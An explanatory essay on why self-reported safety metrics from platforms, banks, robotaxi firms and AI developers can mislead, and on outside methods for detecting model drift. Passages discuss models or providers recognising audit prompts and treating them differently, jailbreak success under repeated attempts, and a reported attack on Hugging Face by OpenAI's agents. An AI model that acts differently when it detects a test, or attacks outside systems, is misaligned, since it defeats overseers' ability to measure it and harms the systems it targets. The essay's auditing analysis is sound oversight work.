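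| Network | In the database (millions) | In the network's report (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 |
| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 |
| X | None | 20.87 |
| YouTube, users' content | 0.17 | 29.95 |
| YouTube, advertisements | 48.98 | 48.25 |

YouTube's report contains more than 170 times as many decisions on users' content as the database does, although its two figures for advertisements differ by less than 2%. Agreement between the two counts is only weak evidence of accuracy, because the networks supply both and may draw them from the same faulty log. Disagreement is more informative, because it means that at least one of the figures is wrong or mislabelled.

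Some of the gaps seem to come from miscategorized decisions. In the database, Snapchat attributed 1.76 million decisions to notices of illegal content from outsiders, but its report lists only 2,961. Snapchat may have filed many of its own decisions under the wrong heading. Misfiling can't explain the whole gap, though, because the database has only about 2.4 million Snapchat records in total, while the report lists almost 20 million decisions Snapchat made on its own initiative.

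*The DSA Transparency Database* (2023), a study of the database's first 100 days, reports that Snapchat credited a few hundred decisions to "trusted flaggers", organisations that EU countries appoint to report illegal content, before any country had appointed one. This was probably an honest mistake, because Snapchat already ran its own programme with the same name. AI developers make honest mistakes too. OpenAI, for example, corrected health scores for GPT-6 Astra that had come from a misconfigured test.

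X's figures are harder to excuse. In its 2023 report, the company said it had used automation for 74.3% of 2 million actions against accounts. Yet it marked every record it sent to the database as non-automated, and claimed to have acted on every item on the day a user posted it. Trujillo and colleagues found that two years later X still marked nearly all its records as non-automated, even though it often acted almost instantly. A common template makes such contradictions easier to find but does not prevent them.

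### What counts as a breach, and out of how many

A company can lower a breach rate by defining a breach narrowly. Meta bans advertisers for fraud only if its automated systems estimate at least a 95% probability of fraud, according to internal documents described in Reuters' *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads*. It charges higher prices to likely scammers who fall below that threshold. If the systems accurately estimate a 90% probability for each of 1,000 advertisers, about 900 of them are fraudsters, but a count of banned advertisers would include none of them.

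The way companies categorize their decisions can also hide information. LinkedIn and Pinterest told the EU that when content breaks both the law and their own rules, they report it only as a breach of their rules. Their reports therefore show hardly any own-initiative decisions on illegal content. Snapchat records both grounds, and marked 28.9% of the decisions under its own rules as also involving illegal content.

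An AI model's reported failure rate depends on how the developer tests it. Suppose a certain jailbreak gets past a safeguard 1% of the time. A developer that tries it once per question will report a failure rate of 1%. But an attacker who can try 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent. The developer's figure is correct, but it understates the risk from a persistent attacker.

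The denominator can be wrong even when it is just a count of users. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents, 8.5 million businesses and about 2 million foreign tourists a month. Even if all of them used YouTube, the total would be 28.5 million, so any rate per user based on the company's figure would be at least 39% too low. Google, which owns YouTube, blames a lack of precise EU guidance and says privacy protections may cause it to count people with several devices more than once. But Trujillo and colleagues point out that the figures cover signed-in users, and Google itself says the number of users should generally not exceed residents plus businesses.

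A rate can also be correct for the records it covers and still omit much of the harm. Suppose a chatbot company has 10 million public conversations a week, and 0.30% of them, or 30,000, are breaches. Its staff hold another 500,000 conversations with an unreleased model that has fewer safeguards, and 2% of those, or 10,000, are breaches. The company can truthfully publish 0.30% for its public product while a quarter of all breaches happen in internal deployment. If it keeps no logs for some business customers, it cannot count their breaches, so even the company does not know the total.

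### How a failing detector hides a rise

Self-reported figures can mislead even when the company is honest. Suppose the chatbot company runs a detector over all 10 million public conversations each week. At first, 0.30% of the conversations are breaches and the detector finds 90% of them. Some months later, the true rate has risen to 0.45%, but the detector finds only 60%. It finds 27,000 breaches a week in both cases, so the reported figure stays the same even though the number of breaches has risen by half.

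| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True breaches | 30,000 (0.30%) | 45,000 (0.45%) |
| Recall | 90% | 60% |
| Breaches found | 27,000 | 27,000 |
| Reported rate | 0.27% | 0.27% |
| Breaches missed | 3,000 | 18,000 |

The reported rate stays at 0.27% while breaches rise by half and missed breaches rise sixfold. No alarm on the reported rate would go off, and a cumulative sum would not help because there is no excess to add up.

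The two changes cancel exactly only because of the numbers chosen for the example, but the same event can easily cause both. If users discover a new way to disguise a forbidden request, the chatbot will answer more forbidden requests, and a detector trained on the old disguises will miss a larger share of those answers. A cheaper detector could have the same effect if the company introduced it just as the chatbot was getting worse.

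The company can find the problem by having people read conversations that the detector passed. A random sample of 10,000 should contain about three breaches before the change and 18 after it. Reading the sample at a minute per conversation takes about 170 hours, so the company might do this once a quarter. It can then estimate the true rate, ignoring false alarms, by dividing the reported rate by recall, which gives 0.27%/0.9 = 0.30% before the change and 0.27%/0.6 = 0.45% after it.

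Networks report the recall of their automated moderation in the DSA's templates, and the figures vary widely. Facebook reported 52% and Instagram 73%. YouTube reported 99.96% for advertisements but 0.15% for users' content, which would mean its detector missed almost all the violating content that users posted. YouTube may have calculated the two figures differently, so it is unclear how badly the detector performs.

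Accuracy, the share of all items that a detector classifies correctly, is much less useful. Facebook reported an accuracy of 100% to four decimal places alongside a recall of 52%. Breaches are so rare that a detector can miss half of them and still be right about nearly every item. In the chatbot example, a detector that never flagged anything would start with an accuracy of 99.7%.

An average recall may also hide a detector's failure in some languages. A network that moderates German well and Maltese badly could still report a high average because it has far more German content. The EU requires separate figures for each of its 24 official languages. Facebook and Instagram supplied all 24, X supplied seven, and Pinterest supplied none.

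### Late figures and chosen figures

The date a company closes its count also affects the result. X sent almost nothing to the EU's database for the first 56 days of the period Trujillo and colleagues studied, then worked through the backlog. The median delay between X's decisions and their records was 30.9 days, compared with 17.6 days for TikTok, which sent nothing on 36 days. The law requires companies to submit these records "without undue delay".

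If the chatbot company took as long as X to record its breaches and closed its count on the last day of each quarter, it would miss at least half of the breaches from the final month. A sudden rise in that month would appear mostly in the next report, three months later. The company could also keep a bad month out of a report by taking longer to confirm the cases. If it published an updated figure for each quarter three months later, readers could see how much the first figure had left out.

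A company chooses which of its figures to publish. In December 2025, a spokesman for Meta told Reuters (2025) that users' reports of scams had fallen by 50% in a year. That could mean that there were fewer scams, that users had given up reporting them, or that scams had become harder to recognise. Meta also had more direct measures. In internal documents that Reuters reviewed, Meta estimated that it showed its users 15 billion scam advertisements a day. It also calculated that, before Taiwan tightened its rules, about 18% of Meta's advertising there broke at least one of the company's own rules on false advertising or banned products. A reader who saw only the fall in user reports could not have judged how large the problem still was.

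### Goodhart's law at a threshold

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. A measure is useful because it tracks something harder to observe. People under pressure to improve the measure look for the easiest way to do so, which may leave what it tracks unchanged.

Meta's public Ad Library, where anyone can search for advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, provides an unusually well-documented case. In 2024 Meta's staff realised that Japanese regulators were searching the library for scams as a simple test of the company. The staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese users searched for most, ran those searches repeatedly, and deleted the fraudulent advertisements they found. An internal memo reported that they found fewer than 100 in the last week of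 the effort and none in the last four days. A senior Japanese politician praised the improvement, and Japan did not impose the identity checks on advertisers that Meta had feared. According to Reuters, Meta then added the tactic to a "general global playbook" for other countries.

Meta's spokesman replied that the company had deleted the scams from its platforms as well as from the library, and that fewer scams in the library mean fewer on the platform. Meta did delete them, but his inference holds only if the advertisements that turn up in searches resemble the rest. Suppose scammers run 100,000 advertisements and the regulators' usual searches turn up 2,000 of them. After Meta deletes those 2,000, the same searches find none, although 98,000 are still running. The documents describe the aim as making problem content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists".

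If an AI developer trains its model to refuse a published set of test questions, the model's score improves, but it may still answer the same questions when they are reworded. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because engineers naturally fix the failures that a test reveals.

A threshold adds to the temptation because a tiny change in the figure can have large consequences. The imaginary company's limit for explosives is a breach rate of 3%. Suppose it counts 62 breaches among 2,000 requests, a rate of 3.1%. If a manager asks staff to recheck the borderline cases and they reclassify two, the rate falls to exactly 3% and nobody has to act. Both reclassifications may be defensible, but rechecking only in weeks when the count is just over the limit biases the figures. Graders who don't know the running total can't recheck selectively in this way, even unconsciously. An outsider with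 a long series of figures could also look for signs of this bias, such as unusually many results just below the limit and very few just above it.

### Banks under pressure

Statistical evidence from banks indicates that self-reported figures become less accurate when accurate reporting costs more. Under the Basel rules, a bank that reports a higher estimate of its daily losses must hold more capital, so a bank that is short of capital has a reason to keep the estimate low. Begley and colleagues collected these estimates from the 2002 to 2013 financial reports of 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe. They also counted exceptions, the days when losses exceeded the estimate. Their data set contained 497 quarterly observations.

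Begley and colleagues separate the honesty of a bank's report from the riskiness of the bank. A bank that takes more risk should report a larger possible loss, but its actual losses should still exceed that figure on only one day in 100. They compared each bank with itself at other times and allowed for market shocks that affected all the banks in a given quarter. When a bank's equity, the owners' share of its funding, was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, the bank had 1.17 more exceptions (days when losses exceeded the reported figure) during that quarter. The average was 0.54 per quarter. Using some simplifying assumptions, they calculate that such a bank understated its possible loss by about 20%.

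The banks hit hardest by the financial crisis may simply have had the worst models. To rule out this innocent explanation, Begley and colleagues looked at the boundary between Basel's green and amber zones, at five exceptions a year. Supervisors start to ask questions once a bank turns amber, so a bank on course to stay green has a strong reason to avoid extra exceptions, and one already headed for amber has less reason to. Banks' incentives therefore change sharply at the boundary, although the quality of their models presumably does not. Banks on course for green averaged 0.28 exceptions in the next quarter, and those headed for amber averaged 2.38.

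This second test has two weaknesses. Only 24 of its 445 observations are in the amber group, and a bank enters that group by having had several exceptions already, which a poor model would also produce. Begley and colleagues answer that poor models could explain the result only if model quality changed abruptly at the boundary, and they still find a gap of about two exceptions when they keep only banks close to it. With so few cases, however, a jump at the boundary is hard to distinguish from a steep but gradual increase. The link between low equity and later exceptions has better support, and it was strongest under stress. In the last quarter of 2008, after the collapse of Lehman Brothers, the same fall in equity was associated with 4.35 extra exceptions.

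A bank can lower its estimate without breaking a rule. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova, in *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, examined three choices that the rules left to 17 large banks between 2002 and 2019:

- Banks that simulated many random scenarios reported about 10% more risk than those that used other methods, such as replaying past market movements.
- Banks that scaled up a one-day estimate to cover ten days reported about 13% more risk than those that calculated the ten-day figure directly.
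- Banks that used more than the required one year of market data reported about 50% more risk.

Banks with little equity were about 30% less likely to make the conservative choices. Outside turbulent periods, the lower estimates did not lead to frequent exceptions, so the usual check would rarely have caught them. A later version of the study, *Strategic Risk Modelling by Banks* (Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova, 2026), adds that banks using a softer simulation method had higher actual market risk but reported less of it.

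A developer that designs its own safety tests has at least as much freedom. It chooses the questions, the number of attempts, the grader and the model's settings, and no rule comparable to Basel's one-year minimum limits most of these choices. If it chooses after seeing the results, it can pick a favourable combination without stating anything false. Fixing the method in advance prevents this kind of selection.

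### The crash report that left out the dragging

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise had to send the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, a written report within a day and an update by the tenth day. Neither mentioned the dragging, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024. Cruise first described it in a report on 3 November, a month after the crash.

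The omission is even stranger because Cruise had already given NHTSA the evidence. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* describes how staff tried to show a recording in a video meeting the morning after the crash, but the part with the dragging did not play. They gave NHTSA a copy later that day, before they filed the first report. Anyone who watched the recording would have known what happened, but statistics compiled from the written reports would have missed the dragging. Cruise made the record false by leaving out one event, without having to invent a figure.

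Cruise later reviewed its earlier reports and added missing details to four of them, all on low-speed crashes without severe injuries. It paid NHTSA a $1.5 million civil penalty and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. California's utilities commission fined it another $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. NHTSA also ordered the company to report every 90 days on the safety metrics it used and their thresholds, including any benchmark that would require it to scale back its operations.

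### When misreporting pays

A company that cares only about expected profit will report honestly if

*p* × *F* > *G*

where *p* is the probability that someone catches the false report, *F* is the penalty and *G* is the gain from misreporting. The gain is whatever an honest report would have cost, such as the income lost when a crossed threshold delays a release.

Suppose the gain from a false report is $20 million. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, so a company that committed a single violation would come out $19 million ahead even if the state caught every false report. The European Union can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, which is $1.2 billion for a company with a turnover of $40 billion. At that fine, a false report would lose the company money on average if the chance of detection exceeded 20/1,200, or one in 60.

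But $1.2 billion is a maximum. If the EU typically imposed a tenth of it, the chance of detection would have to exceed one in six. The penalty also depends on how a law counts violations. Under the US road safety law that applied to Cruise, each day of a violation counts separately. If a $1 million fine worked that way and detection were certain, a false figure that stood for three weeks would cost $21 million, slightly more than the gain.

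The formula also leaves out time. A company gains from misreporting now and pays the penalty later, if at all. Begley and colleagues stress that a bank short of capital may accept a higher charge next year in exchange for relief today, when raising money is most expensive. Similarly, a developer close to running out of funds, or racing a competitor to release a model, might give little weight to a fine three years away.

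Regulators can also deter misreporting by reducing what honest reporting costs a company. Begley and colleagues draw on work by the economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, who showed in 1994 that an offender may prefer to confess if the penalty for confessing is certain but smaller. A regulator of AI developers could follow the NRC, which generally reserves its fines for offences such as wilful misreporting. If honest reporting cost the company $2 million instead of $20 million, a typical EU fine of $120 million would deter misreporting at a detection rate of one in 60 instead of one in six.

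Taiwan is an example of a high penalty combined with a high chance of detection. In 2024 its regulators told Meta that it would have to verify all advertisers' identities and would be fined $180,000 for each scam advertisement from an unverified one. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's total profits in Taiwan, according to Reuters, and Meta complied ahead of the deadline. The fines were for running the advertisements, not for misreporting them. Because advertisements are public, Taiwan could look for violations itself, and it built an AI system to do so. An AI developer's internal logs are much harder to check, which lowers *p* however large the fine.

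The Taiwanese figures also need caution. The government reports that investment scam advertisements fell by 96%, but it had introduced several other measures alongside verification. In Meta's own tests, verification immediately cut scam advertisements by up to 29% in the markets that required it, but Meta's systems then showed the blocked advertisements more often to users in other countries. An indicator limited to Taiwan would show the improvement but not the harm that had moved abroad.

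A company risks more than fines. Cruise's three penalties came to about $2.1 million, but California also revoked its permit and the company suspended driverless operations nationwide (Chapman, 2024, *NHTSA*). The suspension came after California regulators found that Cruise's cars were a danger to the public, so it was not purely a punishment for the report. A developer with a damaged reputation can also lose customers, staff and the benefit of the doubt in its next dispute with a regulator.

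Whistleblowers and leaks make detection more likely than a regulator could alone. Reuters' account of Meta's tactics came from internal documents written by staff in finance, legal, public policy and safety. A scheme that requires many people to write memos is hard to keep secret, but one engineer who quietly narrows a filter may leave no trace.

Personal liability matters because a company and its employees don't always gain from the same things. A manager whose bonus depends on a release might falsify a figure even if the company would lose by it. If managers could go to prison for this, they would have little reason to take that risk for the company's $20 million. Cruise agreed to pay a criminal fine in its settlement with prosecutors, and it no longer employed the people it held responsible.

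The inequality does not apply to unintended errors. A fine cannot deter a company from a mistake it has not noticed, although the threat of a fine may lead it to check its figures more carefully. For honest errors, such as failing to notice that a detector's recall has fallen, requiring the company to measure recall regularly is more useful than raising the penalty.

### What a biased figure can still show

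Even so, outsiders often have no substitute for a developer's own figures. Nobody else can count the breaches in private conversations or the waivers for a safety filter. Meta's internal estimates revealed far more about scams than regulators could find by searching the Ad Library. A published figure also creates a record that investigators can later compare with the logs, and Cruise's case shows that a false one can lead to criminal charges.

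A figure that is consistently too low can still show the direction of change. Suppose the chatbot company's detector had always found only 60% of breaches. When the true rate rose from 0.30% to 0.45%, the reported rate would have risen from 0.18% to 0.27%. Both rates rise by half, so readers could tell that the problem had grown even if they didn't trust the reported levels. For tracking change, a mediocre detector that stays the same is better than a good one that the company keeps changing.

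This defence depends on the bias staying constant, and fixing the method doesn't guarantee that. Even if the detector in the earlier example ran the same code throughout, its recall would fall if users changed how they phrased their requests. The company therefore has to keep measuring recall on new conversations, and readers need to see that figure alongside the rate.

The defence also fails when the bias grows with the problem. A developer with a breach rate far below its threshold has little reason to understate the figure, but one just above the threshold has a strong reason. Its reported rate may then stay flat as the true rate rises. If their risk estimates had been accurate, the banks in the study by Begley and colleagues would have had about 0.63 exceptions a quarter. They averaged 0.09 between 2002 and 2006, which suggests that their estimates were cautious, and 1.52 during the crisis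 of 2007 to 2009. Much of that rise came from volatile markets, but the banks with the least capital had the most exceptions even after accounting for market volatility. A supervisor who had concluded from the calm years that banks overstated their risk would have been wrong in the crisis.

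## What outsiders can measure without the developer's data

Outsiders cannot tell from a developer's own figures whether those figures become more biased as the problem gets worse, so they need evidence that the developer did not produce. They can test the public product, compare the company's documents with its promises, and listen to people who work there or have been harmed by its systems. The table shows how this evidence could contradict four claims by the imaginary chatbot company.

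| Claim | What could contradict it | What outsiders still could not tell |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot refuses requests for explosives | Its replies to test questions | How often real users get help |
| We have not changed the model since March | A shift in its replies to fixed prompts | Whether the model, its settings or the software around it changed |
| We followed our safety framework | The framework and the release documents, read side by side | What staff did before the release |
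| We had no serious incidents this quarter | A victim, a court filing or an employee | How many other incidents there were |

### Asking the same questions again

The simplest test is to send a chatbot the same prompts at intervals and compare the replies. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou did this with the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and reported large changes on several tasks. Critics replied that the tests showed a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. For example, a model that starts putting formatting marks around its code will fail a test that runs the whole reply as code, even if the code itself is as good as before. This objection matters less for compliance drift, because a developer that promised its chatbot would refuse dangerous requests has broken that promise if the chatbot stops refusing them, even if it still could.

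*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that Chen and his co-authors also got inconsistent answers from a single version when they repeated a question, at rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. Kaplan therefore begins with a null test, in which he compares two samples from the same unchanged model, so any difference between them is noise. To measure a trait, such as whether a model accepts being switched off, he writes 30 questions and asks each in six wordings. The six answers to a question tend to be similar, so he counts 30 independent observations rather than 180. The method reliably detects shifts of a few percentage points. Most of the noise comes from the model rather than from the AI judge that grades it, so adding questions improves precision more than using a better judge would.

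Kaplan then deliberately created drift by fine-tuning two small open models (training them further) on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. One model, which reasons before it answers, still gave normal-looking answers when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful, although readings of its internal state had moved steadily. When Kaplan switched the reasoning off, the model's answers shifted as the share of harmful advice increased. An outsider who tests only the default setting could therefore miss drift that appears when a business customer turns reasoning off to save money. Results from two small models don't establish how large the effect would be in a commercial one.

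An outsider needs more requests to detect a smaller change. Suppose the imaginary chatbot helps with 2% of requests for explosives, and a fault raises this to 30%. Sending 30 requests before the fault and 30 after it would reveal the difference about four times in five, using a test with a 5% false alarm rate. Detecting a rise from 2% to 3% equally reliably would take about 3,800 requests in each period. The developer already gets 2,000 such requests a week from its users, but an outsider would have to send thousands of forbidden requests and would probably lose their account.

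### Comparing a service with a reference model

Some developers publish the weights of their models, and other companies then run these models for paying customers. An outsider can run an authentic copy and compare its replies with the service's. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a two-sample test, which asks whether two sets of data could have come from the same source. They send the same prompts to both and measure how alike the replies are:

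distance = *W*₁ + *W*₂ − 2*B*

Here *W*₁ is the average similarity between two replies from the service, *W*₂ is the same for the reference copy, and *B* is the average similarity between one reply from each. Similarity is the number of positions at which two replies have the same character or token (a word or part of a word). If two replies from the same source match at 20 positions on average, and replies from different sources match at 14, the distance is 20 + 20 − 2 × 14 = 12. If the service and the reference copy run the same model, the distance should be close to zero. To check whether chance could explain a distance of 12, the tester can shuffle all the replies into two random groups many times and count how often the groups are at least that far apart.

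In simulations with ten replies per prompt, the test typically detected compressed or watermarked models 77.4% of the time. In the summer of 2024, Gao and her co-authors applied it to 31 endpoints from nine providers, covering four of Meta's Llama models. An endpoint is one model as offered by one provider through its API, the interface that lets other software send it requests. Eleven endpoints matched neither the full-precision weights Meta had published nor a common half-precision version. Perplexity's version of one model was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Together AI, which Liang co-founded, was one of the nine providers, and all its endpoints passed. The paper discloses the connection.

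The test shows that a service differs from the reference, but not why or whether the difference is harmful. Even honest providers use different settings and default instructions, which change the replies. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses this problem and a harder case, in which a provider secretly sends only some requests to a cheaper model. Honest differences in settings tend to change all the replies a little, while secretly switching models for some requests leaves most replies normal and makes a few very unusual. The method therefore looks for individual replies that the advertised model would be unlikely to write.

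Testers must also check that they are reaching the developer's own model. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 24 endpoints at three unofficial resellers of well-known models. Eleven failed a fingerprint check, which identifies a model from its replies to chosen questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash got about 37% of a set of medical questions right through the resellers, compared with 84% through Google's own service. A tester who used a reseller could have wrongly reported that Google's model had got worse. Zhang and colleagues found 187 research papers that had used such services.

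Outsiders cannot run the weights of a closed model such as GPT or Claude, so they can only compare the service's current replies with its earlier ones, as Gao et al. suggest. This comparison cannot detect changes made before the first sample.

### Watching for any change at all

Checking whether a model has changed since an earlier test has become very cheap. The method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) sends a single letter, "x", and requests one token in reply. Some services also return log probabilities, which express how likely each of several possible tokens was under the model. These numbers vary slightly between requests, so the researchers compare averages over many requests. In laboratory tests, the method detected a single step of fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly monitoring for a year would cost $0.14, compared with $146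 for the test by Gao and her co-authors.

The researchers monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for over four months and found 37 suspected changes. One was on xAI's 14 endpoints. None were on OpenAI's 19, so this kind of evidence can also support a developer's claim of stability. When the researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details. Without confirmation from providers, outsiders cannot tell how many of the 37 changes were real or what caused them.

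Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return log probabilities. A provider can also make the test more expensive. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API.

A later method needs only the text a model returns. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts where two words are almost exactly tied as the model's most likely first word. They set the model's temperature, which controls how random its choice of words is, to zero. On most prompts, the model then always begins with the same word. On a tied prompt, it alternates between the two, and even a tiny change to the model can make it begin with the same one every time.

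If a model is equally likely to begin its reply to a prompt with either of two words, three replies will begin with the same word a quarter of the time, even if the model has not changed. If the tester uses five such prompts each day, all five will produce three matching first words on only about one day in a thousand. The researchers tested 53 endpoints for 23 days, using five prompts and collecting three replies to each prompt a day, and counted a change only if it lasted at least four days. They found eight changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them, in which the company had replaced a Mistral model with a different model.

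Anyone who checks such results every day will eventually get a false alarm by chance. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) deals with this by accumulating evidence with a statistic that stays valid however often the tester checks. It also uses the same prompts for every endpoint, so a tester does not have to search for new ones after each change.

### When a change is not a broken promise

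A change in a model's behaviour counts against its developer only if the developer had promised stability. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested how ChatGPT responds to users with delusions or conspiracy theories, with another model, Kimi K2, playing the user in 20-turn conversations. When the researchers tested the same ChatGPT-5 API name again two months later, the balance of harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed. But the name was "gpt-5-chat-latest", and a "latest" label normally points to the newest version. The result shows that an audit can go out of date within two months, but not that OpenAI broke a promise.

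Anthropic says that it "does not update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID". Yet *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that a Claude model behaved differently in June and August under the same ID. One measure of bias had halved while a related one stayed the same, so an overall score could have hidden the change. How the model decided when to reason before answering had also changed. The paper attributes the difference to the serving layer, the software that passes requests to the model. If so, the weights may have been identical, as Anthropic promised, while its customers received different behaviour. Outsiders cannot use test prompts to determine whether this software counts as "configuration", because that depends on what Anthropic meant by the word. Attestation, a cryptographic proof of what is running, could at least establish which weights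 and software were in use.

Faults in that software can be serious. Chauvin, Lalanne and their co-authors cite bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure that worsened Claude's replies in 2025 and went undetected for weeks. At the peak, they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. At that rate, an outsider who sent the model one prompt an hour would have encountered the bugs about four times a day, but only a test sensitive to these particular bugs would have detected them.

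Outsiders may also be testing a different product from the one most people use. Researchers prefer the API because a program can send it thousands of questions, while most consumers use the website or app. Kirgis and colleagues compared the two by having research assistants copy messages into the ChatGPT website by hand. OpenAI offers certain API models specifically so that researchers can evaluate the chat product, but the API version of GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour as the website version, which referred users to outside help 40 times as often. GPT-5 showed a smaller gap in the opposite direction, with more harmful behaviour on the website.

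The study had 14 conversations for each combination of model and interface, and its two human graders agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.41 for individual turns and behaviours). A study this size, with this level of agreement, can detect a reversal or a 40-fold gap, but probably not a change of a few percentage points.

### When the test is recognised

A dishonest provider could learn to recognise outside tests and treat them differently from ordinary traffic. Identical one-letter prompts sent every hour are easy to spot. Chauvin, Le Merrer and their co-authors admit this, but argue that special treatment would risk leaving inconsistencies elsewhere and that getting caught would damage the provider more than an undisclosed update. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed their test to avoid recognisable patterns. According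 to *DiFR* (2025), the test needs only one reply per prompt from the service, which is compared with a larger set of replies, typically 100, from an authentic copy of the model. If the service runs the same model, its replies should rank high, low and in the middle equally often. Because the test requires a copy, outsiders can't use it on closed models.

The model may also recognise a test without any help from its developer. Kaplan found no less drift on the questions that looked most like tests than on the others, but he cannot rule out the problem. He also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to detect the evaluation. Testers can reduce both risks by basing prompts on ordinary conversations, keeping them secret and replacing them regularly. The old and new sets of prompts have to overlap for a while.

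Outsiders cannot prompt a model that the developer uses only internally. Prompts also cannot show whether the company finished a test on time or how its staff handled a warning. Outsiders have to look for that in documents and testimony.

### Scoring companies on what they publish

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on subjects such as red-teaming, security and public reporting. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own words. They searched each company's publications up to the end of 2024 and gave a point for each indicator where they found enough evidence. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which signed a year after the first companies, scored lowest, at 13%. The average was 53%.

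A missing point means Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, so a company that protected its model weights well but said nothing about it would score zero for security. The researchers used only material from the companies and excluded leaks and news reports. They acknowledge that seven of the eight commitments did not require the companies to publish anything, and that full openness about security could help thieves.

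A point can be equally misleading. Fourteen companies got full credit for marking AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they had no models that produced any. Meta got a point for protecting children because it partners with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. The researchers gave credit for a constructive step even if the company contradicted it elsewhere.

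The scores are also less precise than they look. Each indicator is worth 3.3 points, so OpenAI's lead over Anthropic (80%) comes from a single indicator. The two scorers initially disagreed on 24% of their decisions. The average for the security of model weights is 17% in one part of the paper and 22.9% in another. The difference exactly matches the effect of Palantir's score for this commitment, which is 0% in the text and 100% in the table.

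The study's findings can still contradict a company's account of itself. Salesforce cited its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report faults, as evidence that it had met a commitment. Wang and colleagues gave it no point because Salesforce had not stated that the programme covered its AI systems. Half of the companies scored zero on rewarding outside reports of weaknesses. Wang and colleagues note that without clear legal protection, researchers may fear being sued for testing a system. That fear would discourage tests that involve sending a model thousands of requests about explosives.

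Measuring drift would require a second round of scoring on the same 30 indicators to find points that companies had lost. A lost point might mean only that a company had removed an old web page, so the scorers would need to archive every document they relied on.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Documents provide stronger evidence when a company has made a specific promise and then describes a specific release. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first model to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) also treats the model as High in biology, but not in AI self-improvement.

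Within days a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking the framework, as Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The framework requires extra safeguards to stop models with High cyber capability from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI did not appear to have put these in place before the release. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks and forbids misleading statements about whether they do, so the group was also accusing OpenAI of breaking the law.

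OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It reads the framework as requiring these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the intent in the system card. OpenAI said that indirect tests and the judgement of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had indicated that the model lacked such autonomy, but conceded that it had no definitive way to measure this.

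The Midas Project countered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous. On 10 February, the California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation.

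Both sides agreed on the model's cyber rating but disagreed about what the framework required. Outsiders could see the issue because OpenAI had published both, but they could not settle it. On OpenAI's reading, the answer depends on the model's autonomy, and the evidence for that came from OpenAI's own tests and advisers. Even if OpenAI's reading is right, clarifying it later creates a problem. Outsiders cannot know beforehand what would count as a breach if a developer can explain what a threshold means in the same document that announces a model has crossed it. SB 53 makes this more important, since a company that must follow its framework has a reason to prefer a reading under which it has already complied.

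### Victims, users and employees

Victims sometimes disclose an incident before the developer does. In July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed an attack by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did. Until OpenAI traced the attack to its agents, it could honestly have left it out of a published list of its incidents. A victim can show that an attack took place, but may not know whose model was behind it.

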